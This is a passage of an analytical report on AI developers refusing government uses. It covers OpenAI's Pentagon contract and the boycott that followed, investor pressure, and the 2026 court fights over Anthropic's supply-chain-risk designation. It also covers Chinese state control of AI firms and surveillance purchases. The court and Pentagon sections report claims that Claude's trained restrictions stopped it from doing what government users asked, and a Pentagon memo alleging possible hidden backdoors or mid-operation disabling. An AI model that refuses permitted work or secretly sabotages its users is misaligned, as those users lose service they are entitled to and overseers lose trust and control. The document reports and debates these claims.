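In September 2026, after a freedom of information lawsuit, the Pentagon released contract documents, one of which called for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates" (The Intercept, 2026). OpenAI said it had rejected that language and that the final agreement did not include it, but a Justice Department lawyer at one point told The Intercept's reporters that the document was the signed version. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right because the documents are heavily redacted. A model that rarely refuses is useful to an intelligence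 analyst whose ordinary questions are about violence, but it would also remove one of the few obstacles to improper requests.

### Did the boycott last?

The boycott had no visible effect on ChatGPT's use after the spring. OpenAI reported more than a billion active users at the end of July (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). By December ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers (Faisal, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, 2026). The December subscriber total includes business subscriptions, which the February total of 50 million did not. Some boycotters may never have come back, but the loss of even 2.5 million people would not be visible in growth of roughly 300 million.

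*ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reports Sensor Tower data showing that ChatGPT's share of the chatbot market fell to 46.4% in May, with Google's Gemini at 27.7% and Claude at 10.3%. Gemini's large share makes moral objections an unlikely explanation for most of the decline, because Google also sells AI to the Pentagon, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), which draws on records of the department's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Gemini's American downloads also rose on the weekend of the announcement, but a boycotter who switched to it had moved from one military supplier to another.

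OpenAI's revenue shows a similar pattern. The company missed several monthly sales targets early in 2026, but Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) attributed this to Anthropic gaining business from programmers and large companies. OpenAI had also missed a target for ChatGPT users at the end of 2025, before anyone was boycotting it over the Pentagon. Revenue then grew by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

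Some companies may have chosen Claude partly because they admired Anthropic's refusal, but these figures cannot separate that motive from a preference for its coding tools. The boycott had its effect in the first three days, when OpenAI could not know how long it would last. OpenAI's subscriptions have since grown, so it may be less worried by the next boycott.

### Investors

Shareholders have mostly voted against limits on surveillance sales. In May 2019 campaigners put two resolutions about Rekognition to Amazon's annual meeting. One, which asked the company to stop selling the software to governments unless the board found that it did not threaten civil rights, got 2.4% of the vote. The other, which asked for an independent study of the risks, got about 27.5%. Amazon paused police use a year later, under pressure from the protests after George Floyd's death.

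Microsoft's shareholders rejected two related proposals in December 2025. More than 60 investors, holding about $80 million of its shares, had proposed a report on how well the company prevents customers from misusing its technology. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owned more than 1% of Microsoft, backed the other proposal, for a report on the risks of operating in countries with serious human rights problems. A similar campaign at Alphabet would have almost no chance, because the founders hold a special class of shares that gives them about half the votes.

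Funds can also refuse to own a company, as Storebrand did with Palantir. Norway's wealth fund has an ethics council that recommends such exclusions, but in November 2025 parliament suspended the system while the government rewrote the rules. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had warned that the existing rules could force the fund to sell its shares in companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet over their work for Israel. These companies make up so much of the stock market that excluding them would have changed the whole fund. Berk and van Binsbergen argued that such a sale would barely hurt the companies, but Norway's politicians were worried about its effect on Norway.

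Other investors push companies towards government work. In March 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led a $275 million investment in Flock Safety, which sells number-plate cameras to American police forces. A year later, Reuters reported that some of Anthropic's investors wanted it to calm its dispute with the Pentagon. They had invested billions of dollars in the company, whose customers were mostly private businesses, and feared that the government would scare those customers away.

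## What happens when a government punishes a developer for refusing?

In February 2026 the Trump administration punished Anthropic for keeping two limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude, and it aimed much of the punishment at Anthropic's other customers. The company's sales still grew severalfold that year. But a judge suspended the harshest measures within a month, so the growth is only partial evidence that commercial revenue protects a developer that refuses.

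### Two years under the limits

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and for two years officials did not treat Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare as a danger. They gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which relies mostly on undisputed facts. The Pentagon then reached an agreement with Anthropic, with both bans in place.

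The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. It thought Claude was too unreliable to run weapons that pick and attack targets without a person's approval, and that existing law did not cover what AI could do in surveillance. From December, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, exchanged emails and draft contract language. The emails stayed respectful, but Pete Hegseth's January order for "any lawful use" clauses presumably made it harder for Michael to grant an exception.

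The argument was also becoming public. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on AI abuses within democracies, and he repeated the case in a newspaper interview in February. The press quoted Hegseth as saying the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security systems, and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the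 restrictions.

The two threats nearly contradict each other, because the Act would have treated Claude as essential to national security and the designation would treat it as a hazard. The legal affairs site Lawfare noted that by Friday the administration had apparently dropped the threat to use the Act, so no court has had to decide whether the Act can force a developer to remove its limits. If it can, private customers offer no protection, since the government would get the model however much the company was willing to lose.

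Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

### The ban

At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, President Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

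That last order went much further than canceling a contract. Read literally, it would have cut Anthropic off from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, because all three sell to the Pentagon. Anthropic depends on their marketplaces and computing power.

Civilian agencies immediately began removing Claude. They included the Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs, the Securities and Exchange Commission and a housing finance regulator with no role in national security. The National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders.

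The Pentagon completed the paperwork afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memo on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the determination the next day. It was the first time the government had designated an American company in this way, according to *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026), a note to contractors from the law firm Mayer Brown. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract to say "I think we are very close here".

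Michael's email makes the designation look like a bargaining tool. His memo called Anthropic a hostile party whose model could contain hidden biases or backdoors, which a new contract would not fix. This weakens the more charitable reading that the Pentagon thought the danger came from Anthropic's terms and that a better contract would remove it.

### Reaching Anthropic through its customers

The law firm Goodwin (2026) described contractors scrambling to find out whether they could still use Claude, even for work unrelated to the Pentagon. One Anthropic partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. At least a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and some investors raised the same ones. Trade associations told the California court that companies had ended contracts and frozen partnerships.

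Anthropic forecast that if the full ban stood, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. It put the total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". The company had an interest in making the damage look large, because it was asking a judge for emergency relief. Even so, a loss of $2 billion would have been twenty times the Pentagon agreement's maximum value of $100 million a year.

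On 26 March Judge Rita Lin of the California court suspended the President's ban, Hegseth's post and the designation. The administration then had to remove its label from the company, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals Court Rebuffs Anthropic in Latest Round of AI Battle* (2026). But the Pentagon had issued a second designation under another law, and on 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend it. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

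The surviving designation covers only work on Pentagon contracts. Government lawyers told Judge Lin that contractors could still use Claude for other federal work and for private customers, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, an update from the law firm Wiley. But contractors faced much more confusing demands. By July agencies were asking them to find Claude in their systems, remove it and certify that they had stopped using it, and Mayer Brown found that offices within the same agency sent different forms with different deadlines. Some large contractors also asked their suppliers whether they planned to use Anthropic's products. A false answer could be a crime, and some of the requests arguably went further than the contracts required.

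Such a company can keep Claude for its private work and prove that the two sides of its business are separate, or it can drop Claude. Dropping it is often simpler. After the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation in September, lawyers at Blank Rome listed dropping Anthropic's products entirely as one option contractors should assess, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The designation can therefore cost Anthropic sales that the law does not restrict.

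### What happened to sales

Anthropic's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the time the company filed confidentially for its share sale a few months later, according to Particle News. Investors had just put in $65 billion at a valuation of about $965 billion. Its later filings imply that quarterly revenue rose from about $4.6 billion in the first quarter to $17 billion in the third.

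The government cited this growth in court to argue that Anthropic had suffered no real stigma. Judge Lin replied that sales made after her injunction were weak evidence of what the ban would have done. She was right about the widest version of the ban, which lasted only 27 days. But the Pentagon-only designation stayed in force throughout, and the company still grew enormously.

Demand had also left Anthropic short of computing power, and it was buying capacity from Amazon, Google and Broadcom and renting a data centre linked to Elon Musk. A developer in that position loses little when a customer leaves, because it can sell the freed computing time to others. A company with idle servers would lose much more from each departure, as Anthropic might if demand for AI slowed. Nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have grown without the dispute, and some customers may have chosen Claude because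 of the refusal.

Anthropic's October prospectus still warned investors that government actions and attitudes could cause lost revenue, disruption and reputational harm, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies, especially government contractors, routinely give such warnings, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026), but Anthropic's described something that had already happened.

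### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Congress sends challenges to them to different courts, as the law firm Jones Walker explained.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Year passed | 2011 | 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
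| Purchases it can reach | The Pentagon's national security systems | Those of any agency, though so far only the Pentagon's |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation set aside on 27 August 2026 | Exclusion upheld, 2–1, on 25 September 2026 |

Judge Lin ruled that the President's ban, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation were unlawful retaliation for speech protected by the First Amendment. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the punishment would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. On the last point, she relied on the officials' words. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael's memo cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

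The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly, and Lin found that it had not proved this. The two limits had been in the contract for two years, and nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. She also found the punishment far too broad for its stated purpose, since it covered civilian agencies and contractors' private business.

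Lin also rejected most of the government's security case. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude mid-operation. By the summer the government had stopped defending that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other opaque AI model, which left "trust" as its only argument. Meanwhile officials were discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model with strong hacking abilities. News reports in April indicated that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it. Lin also held that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond and had exceeded what Section 3252 allows. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

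The judge's ruling best protects developers that defend their refusals in public. She counted even Anthropic's private explanations of its limits as protected speech, but her evidence of the government's motive came mostly from officials' anger at the publicity. A developer that refused without explanation and lost its other government work would have a harder case.

The D.C. Circuit considered the broader 2018 law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and those restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked on more than one occasion. The majority concluded that the company could therefore manipulate a product to deny its function. The law required no bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses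 D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog report on the opinion, quotes Katsas as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Anthropic also argued that it had no way to switch off a deployed model. The majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon could not keep using an old version forever. On free speech, the judges found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI.

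The two courts can both be right about the statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. They differ more on motive, though they asked different questions. Katsas dismissed the idea that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for advocating AI regulation, while Lin found that officials were punishing it for publicly criticizing the Pentagon.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought words such as "sabotage" showed that Congress meant to cover deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

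The majority's reading of "any person" follows the text closely, but it has a strange result. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If that training creates a supply chain risk, nearly all of them fit the definition, and the Secretary can choose which to exclude. The Act requires him to find that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but this may not restrain him much, because the majority let him make "a clean break" without examining how each contractor used Claude.

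On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. The court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion remains in force while the request is pending.

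### Who should decide?

The Pentagon has a serious case beyond the wording of the statutes. Voters choose the President, Congress writes the laws and senators confirm the Secretary of War, but nobody elected Amodei. If he can forbid two lawful uses, another chief executive could forbid the use of his company's technology to defend an ally he disliked. A military with a dozen suppliers, each with its own rules, might also struggle to keep track of how it could use its software. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit took this view, writing that in a republic the President and the Secretary must balance the risks of the technology.

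Restrictions can also fail the military in an emergency, when an officer under attack cannot wait for a company's permission. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned how a contractor was using Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the 3 January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a pro-Trump think tank, argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of critical software creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. Lawfare thought the administration's actions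 had serious legal problems, but accepted that Claude posed some concerning reliability issues from the government's point of view.

Anthropic had answers to some of this. It had no technical means to enforce the two limits, and the Pentagon tested each model before using it. Amodei had confirmed before the ban that he did not object to Claude's use in the disputed operation. The best-documented refusals of government requests, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, came from the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov.

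Anthropic's better argument is that a company that declines to sell something does not have a veto over the government. The Pentagon could use another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said at the appeal hearing that if the model did not meet the government's needs, the government could simply not buy it. The Pentagon can reasonably reply that it would still find Claude inside products it bought from other contractors. That would justify telling those contractors to keep Claude out of their Pentagon work, but not Hegseth's order that they stop all business with Anthropic, or a ban on the Treasury using Claude.

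The democratic argument is also stronger for battlefield use than for domestic surveillance. Elected officials answer to voters for how they fight a war, but domestic surveillance can target the people who want to vote them out. Until Congress passes laws that cover the technology, a supplier's refusal may be the only limit on its use, though a weak one if the government can buy from another supplier.

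The Pentagon turned to other suppliers, first OpenAI. By June it said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and would no longer depend on one provider, Fortune (2026) reported. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, as did former military leaders, trade associations and 149 former judges. Rival companies still sold to the Pentagon despite this support for Anthropic.

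### The June export control

In June the administration also imposed an export control on Anthropic, and the company sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against it. The control could easily look like further retaliation. That weekend a Pentagon official posted that the department had "kicked Anthropic out of our building" three months earlier, and that every passing day showed it had been right to do so.

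The post shows that officials were still hostile, but Fortune did not show that the refusal caused the export control. The government had another possible motive, because Anthropic's newest models were so good at hacking that the company had limited access to Mythos in April. The White House had also held talks about Mythos that month, which Anthropic called productive. Those talks would be odd if the administration simply wanted to hurt the company.

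Whatever the reason, the order affected customers the Pentagon could not reach. A Frankfurt bank with no American government contracts has little reason to fear Hegseth, but an export control can stop Anthropic from selling to it.

### What refusing cost

The refuse-or-comply comparison gives a rough idea of what Anthropic risked in February. Its annualised revenue R was about $14 billion, and the contract G was worth at most $0.1 billion a year, or 0.7% of R. If "multiple billions" means $3 billion, the threatened loss was about 21% of R. Nobody knows how many customers and staff the company would have lost by complying, so this estimate uses the model's illustrative figures of 5% of revenue for lost customers and $0.1 billion for lost staff. Complying would then have cost $0.8 billion.

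Refusing would have cost $0.1 billion plus $3 billion multiplied by the chance of retaliation, which equals the cost of complying when that chance is about 23%. Hegseth had told Amodei in person what he would do, so the real chance was surely higher, unless Anthropic was confident that a court would step in quickly. If retaliation had been certain and had lasted all year, refusing would have cost less than complying only if customers who provided more than 21% of the company's revenue would have left in protest at its compliance. Tesla lost more than that over Musk's politics, but OpenAI lost far less from the ChatGPT boycott.

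A company that cared only about money would therefore probably have given in. The refusal fits better with Anthropic's own explanation, that dropping the limits would contradict its founding purpose. Commercial revenue let Anthropic act on that conviction, because it could pay for two lawsuits and wait for the courts, which a vendor whose only customer was the government could not have done.

The same revenue gave the administration something to threaten. The Pentagon could withdraw only $0.1 billion a year of its own spending, but it could put billions at risk by frightening contractors and cloud companies. Judge Lin's injunction removed most of that power. On the figures above, refusing is cheaper than complying if the punishment that survives in court costs the developer less than $0.7 billion a year.

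Growth may also have reduced the share of Anthropic's revenue at risk. A loss of $3 billion would have been about 9% of the $33.2 billion it earned in the first nine months of 2026. But its sales to defence contractors might have grown as fast as the rest of the business, and the government would then have as much leverage over the company as before.

If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, the Pentagon can lawfully exclude a company that insists on limits, even one with honest motives, but only from Pentagon work. The next refusal will therefore cost some developers more than others. A developer that sells mainly to hospitals, shops and foreign banks could absorb the loss. One that reaches most of its customers through defence contractors might lose nearly all its business, and would have good reason to accept the Pentagon's terms.

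## Do developers funded or directed by the state serve repression more readily?

Chinese AI developers have far less room to refuse their government than Anthropic had, whether they depend on state money or private sales. Anthropic got an injunction within a month. A Chinese company that defied the security services could not expect a court to protect it, and its founder might risk more than a lost contract. Chinese companies also have a commercial reason to cooperate, since the best research on China suggests that working for the police helps a company sell to shops, banks and foreign buyers.

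### How the Chinese state directs private firms

Public money reaches AI firms through police and city contracts and through investment. In January 2025 state-backed investors set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion), and many cities run their own funds. Zhipu, a Beijing company that trains the GLM models, raised about 1.8 billion yuan in early 2025 in rounds that included state investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. In 2024 it had lost almost 3 billion yuan, and its revenue was only about a sixth of what it raised in those rounds. A developer in that position may have many private customers and still need officials' goodwill to stay in business.

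The state can also gain influence with a small investment. A "golden share" is a small stake, usually 1%, that lets a state investor appoint a director or veto some decisions. In 2021 an investor linked to the internet regulator bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which makes the Doubao chatbot, and took one of its three board seats. In 2023 a similar investor took 1% of a subsidiary of Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. ByteDance says the stake does not affect its business outside China. The state seems to use these stakes mainly to control what Chinese users can see.

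Most large Chinese companies have a Communist Party committee. The Party's constitution calls for a branch wherever three or more members work, and company law requires firms to accommodate it. Many branches do little more than hold study sessions. Outsiders cannot tell how often committees overrule managers at private firms, but the committees give the Party people inside each company who can report on it.

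China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law. Lawyers disagree about how far this duty extends. Huawei, the telecom equipment maker, obtained a legal opinion that the law does not oblige companies to plant backdoors in their products, and another article requires intelligence agencies to respect human rights. These assurances are hard to rely on, because no company is known to have fought an intelligence request in a Chinese court. American companies also face secret orders, but Yahoo was able to challenge one before a judge and appeal.

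The government can also punish firms outside these channels. In October 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, publicly criticised financial regulators. Within days the regulators halted the share sale of his payments company, Ant, which would have raised more than $34 billion, and Ma disappeared from public view for about three months. The refuse-or-comply model assumed this kind of threat for state-captured developers.

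Since 2023, China has required any chatbot offered to its public to reflect "core socialist values". Under a technical standard issued in 2024, developers are expected to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, on topics such as subversion, and to ensure that it refuses at least 95% of them in a test. Every developer with Chinese consumers therefore censors to some extent, and those with the most consumers censor the most.

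### Protests and police purchases

These channels show what the state could demand, but not how firms behave. Some of the best evidence on firms' behavior comes from face recognition in China, where agencies publish their purchases and firms must register new software. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used these records in *AI-tocracy* to examine whether local unrest leads the police to buy more AI, whether the AI reduces later unrest, and whether the suppliers then develop more products.

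They identified 7,837 face recognition firms and matched them to nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. About 28,000 of the contracts were for public security, and 1,095 firms, or 14%, had won at least one of these. In a 2018 contract, a city police department in the northeastern province of Heilongjiang ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. The economists measured unrest with a database that extracts events from news reports. It listed 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020.

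Police bought more face recognition and more high-resolution cameras after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, a district the size of a large city and its surroundings, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), police purchases of face recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. That is roughly 0.7 extra contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 per prefecture each quarter. A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer people and more of the new recruits had desk jobs, a saving in labour that makes mass surveillance affordable.

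Unrest and police spending could both rise for some other reason, such as a local economic boom. The economists therefore used the weather to predict unrest, because thunder or heavy rain can keep protesters at home but presumably doesn't affect a police department's software purchases. An algorithm chose from 18 weather measures, in combination with whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day, to predict local unrest. Police bought more after the unrest predicted this way, and the effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

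This method fails if weather affects purchases other than through unrest. A flood, for example, might persuade a city to buy cameras for reasons unrelated to protest. The economists controlled for local income and government revenue, and found that weather alone did not predict police purchases. But weather alone did not strongly predict unrest either. The method works only on days when there is unrest elsewhere, so part of its power comes from the timing of protests across the country. It provides good evidence that unrest causes purchases, though weaker evidence than a true experiment would.

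The evidence that the technology works is weaker. In prefectures where police had already bought one standard deviation more AI, weather that favoured protest produced about a quarter less unrest than elsewhere. Where police had bought a lot of both AI and cameras, the reduction was about half. AI bought by schools, hospitals and other agencies made no clear difference, which suggests that the reduction came from policing rather than from a generally modern local government. However, police departments chose how much to buy, and those that bought the most may also have recruited more informers. In two of the paper's four main tests, the effect was statistically significant only at the loosest conventional level. Better-equipped police might also be better at keeping protests out of the news, but the economists found similar levels of unrest in other sources, including Radio Free Asia, an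 American-funded broadcaster.

### What police work does for ordinary sales

The third question matters most for commercial revenue. The economists called a police contract politically motivated if it followed a quarter of above-average unrest in the prefecture. In the two years after winning its first such contract, a firm released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About half of these were for commercial customers, such as shops. Firms also became 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting, a large change given that only about 1% of such firms exported at all. The firms had not been growing unusually fast before the contracts.

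Winning any government contract might help a firm, so the economists compared police contracts with those from other agencies in equally restless places. Police contracts led to about 5.5 more commercial products than the others. When the economists controlled for firm size and contract value, the difference fell to two and was no longer statistically significant, except in the version based on weather. They argue, reasonably, that controlling for contract value removes part of the effect they want to measure, but the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

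A companion study, *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022), offers an explanation for the benefit. Face recognition software must be trained on enormous numbers of faces, ideally the same faces from many angles, and Chinese street cameras collect these. A company that processes the footage for the police can reuse the data, or the software trained on it, in a product that tracks shoppers around a store. One founder of a Chinese AI firm said in 2019 that government data was the biggest source of data for companies like his.

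To separate the effect of data from the effect of money or connections, the economists compared police contracts with one another. They called a contract data-rich if the prefecture had an above-average number of new surveillance cameras per resident, and data-scarce if it had fewer. Firms with data-rich contracts released about two more commercial products over three years than firms with data-scarce ones. The two groups had followed similar trends before the contracts. But prefectures with many cameras may be better customers in other ways, and the economists used the number of cameras to infer how much data each firm received.

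According to Yang in Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage* (2022), government work does not have to leave a firm with fewer engineers for its commercial products, because the firm can use the same algorithm for both.

The refuse-or-comply model left this out. It treated the government contract as worth G and nothing more. If the contract also raises commercial revenue R by a share d, a firm that refuses loses that growth too, and refusing is cheaper only when:

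aR + S > G + dR + prR

In the original example, with $10 billion of revenue and a 10% chance of retaliation, refusing the police contract cost the company $0.3 billion less than complying. If the contract would also raise its commercial revenue by more than 3%, the company would comply. That growth is worth more to a company with a larger commercial business, so revenue from private customers becomes a reason to take the contract, unless more customers would leave in protest than the better product would attract. Chinese shoppers are unlikely to know which police department's cameras trained the software in a store, and organising a boycott would be risky if they did.

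Language model developers may benefit less from government data than face recognition firms do. They train their models mostly on text from the internet, and a police archive of confessions would add little to a chatbot that writes marketing copy. Government work can still pay for computing power and expose a firm to difficult problems, but nobody has measured these benefits for language models as the economists did for face recognition. The economists used data that stop in 2019 and 2020, before the chatbot boom, and counted new software products without measuring their quality. They warn against concluding that China's political stability rests mainly on AI, or that its AI industry rests mainly on repression.

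The studies compare contracts rather than types of ownership. Their sample includes Hikvision, a state-controlled camera maker, and Yitu, a private start-up, but they do not report whether state-controlled or private firms were more willing to work with the police. They do show that private firms had commercial reasons to do so.

### Selling to other governments

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI, mostly face recognition, from 2008 to 2021. China accounted for 250 of them and the United States for 215. Chinese firms sold to 83 of the hundred largest economies, and American firms sold to 57.

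Chinese firms were especially likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies. The gap between those countries and mature democracies was 22 percentage points larger for surveillance AI than for China's other advanced exports, such as robots. American exports showed no such difference. This may be because American firms avoid these customers, but only 3 of the 23 American companies in the data had announced a policy against such sales, and the pattern was similar before the first did so in 2018.

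The timing of purchases is the best evidence of what the buyers wanted. An autocracy or weak democracy was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in a year when unrest rose by one standard deviation. Purchases did not rise in the years before the unrest, and mature democracies did not buy more when unrest rose. Governments facing unrest also did not buy more American surveillance AI. The simplest version of the main result is only marginally significant, and the data cover only sales that companies announced, so they miss secret deals.

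The claim that these imports entrench dictators is much less certain. Elections became less fair in countries that bought a lot of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. Among those that bought more than the median amount, 1 of 21 later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 that bought less. But the imports may not have caused this, since a government determined to keep power may both rig elections and buy cameras, as the economists acknowledge. Buying American technology during unrest was associated with a similar decline in election fairness, though the estimate is less precise.

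### Language models in security work

Chinese security agencies are now buying and using newer kinds of AI. *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (Mei 2026), a RAND report, finds that the Party increasingly relies on "intelligentization", its term for building AI into internal security work. The report describes this as a workaround, because Xi Jinping has centralised political authority over internal security but the agencies that do the work remain fragmented. AI platforms are supposed to let the central leadership see what those agencies are doing. The report says this may create new weaknesses even as it removes old ones.

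Firms probably exaggerate what some of their products for these agencies can do. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) reports that companies at a police equipment fair in Beijing in June 2026 promoted cameras that they said could measure a suspect's vital signs and even core motivation. A camera can plausibly estimate a pulse from tiny changes in skin colour, but there is no good evidence that it can read a person's motives. An officer who believed the claim could still harm a suspect by acting on it.

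The evidence for censorship is better. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported that a researcher had found an unsecured database on a server of Baidu, the Chinese search company. It held 133,000 pieces of text for training a language model to flag sensitive content. Nobody has established who built it. The examples went well beyond the usual banned topics and included a complaint about local police extorting business owners. Older censorship software looks for keywords, while a language model can recognise a complaint that avoids all of them. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank partly funded by the Australian government, reported in December 2025 that Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance also sell AI censorship tools to other companies. If so, these companies make money from censorship that the law requires.

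American developers have provided some of the most detailed evidence, because Chinese officials have used their chatbots. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned a user who wanted help with a proposal for a system to track the travel of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority that the government has detained in very large numbers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an account linked to someone in Chinese law enforcement who had used ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations". The reports suggested that at least hundreds of staff ran thousands of fake accounts to silence critics in China and abroad. Their methods included filing mass complaints against dissidents' social media accounts, forging documents and impersonating American officials.

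The same user asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, and later status reports indicated that the campaign went ahead without it. The reports also mentioned mostly Chinese AI models running on the operation's own computers. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations, called the operations "large scale, resource intensive and sustained", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

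OpenAI's account relies largely on what one official wrote, and officials exaggerate in status reports, though the company did find online activity that matched some of the tactics. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that Chinese AI is dangerous, since it competes with Chinese AI. In the case described in its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), accounts that probably originated in China wrote social media posts against new American data centres and aimed at Chinese people overseas. OpenAI's interest is even stronger in this case because it needs those data centres. The posts were propaganda, which counts as repression only if it helps to intimidate or silence people.

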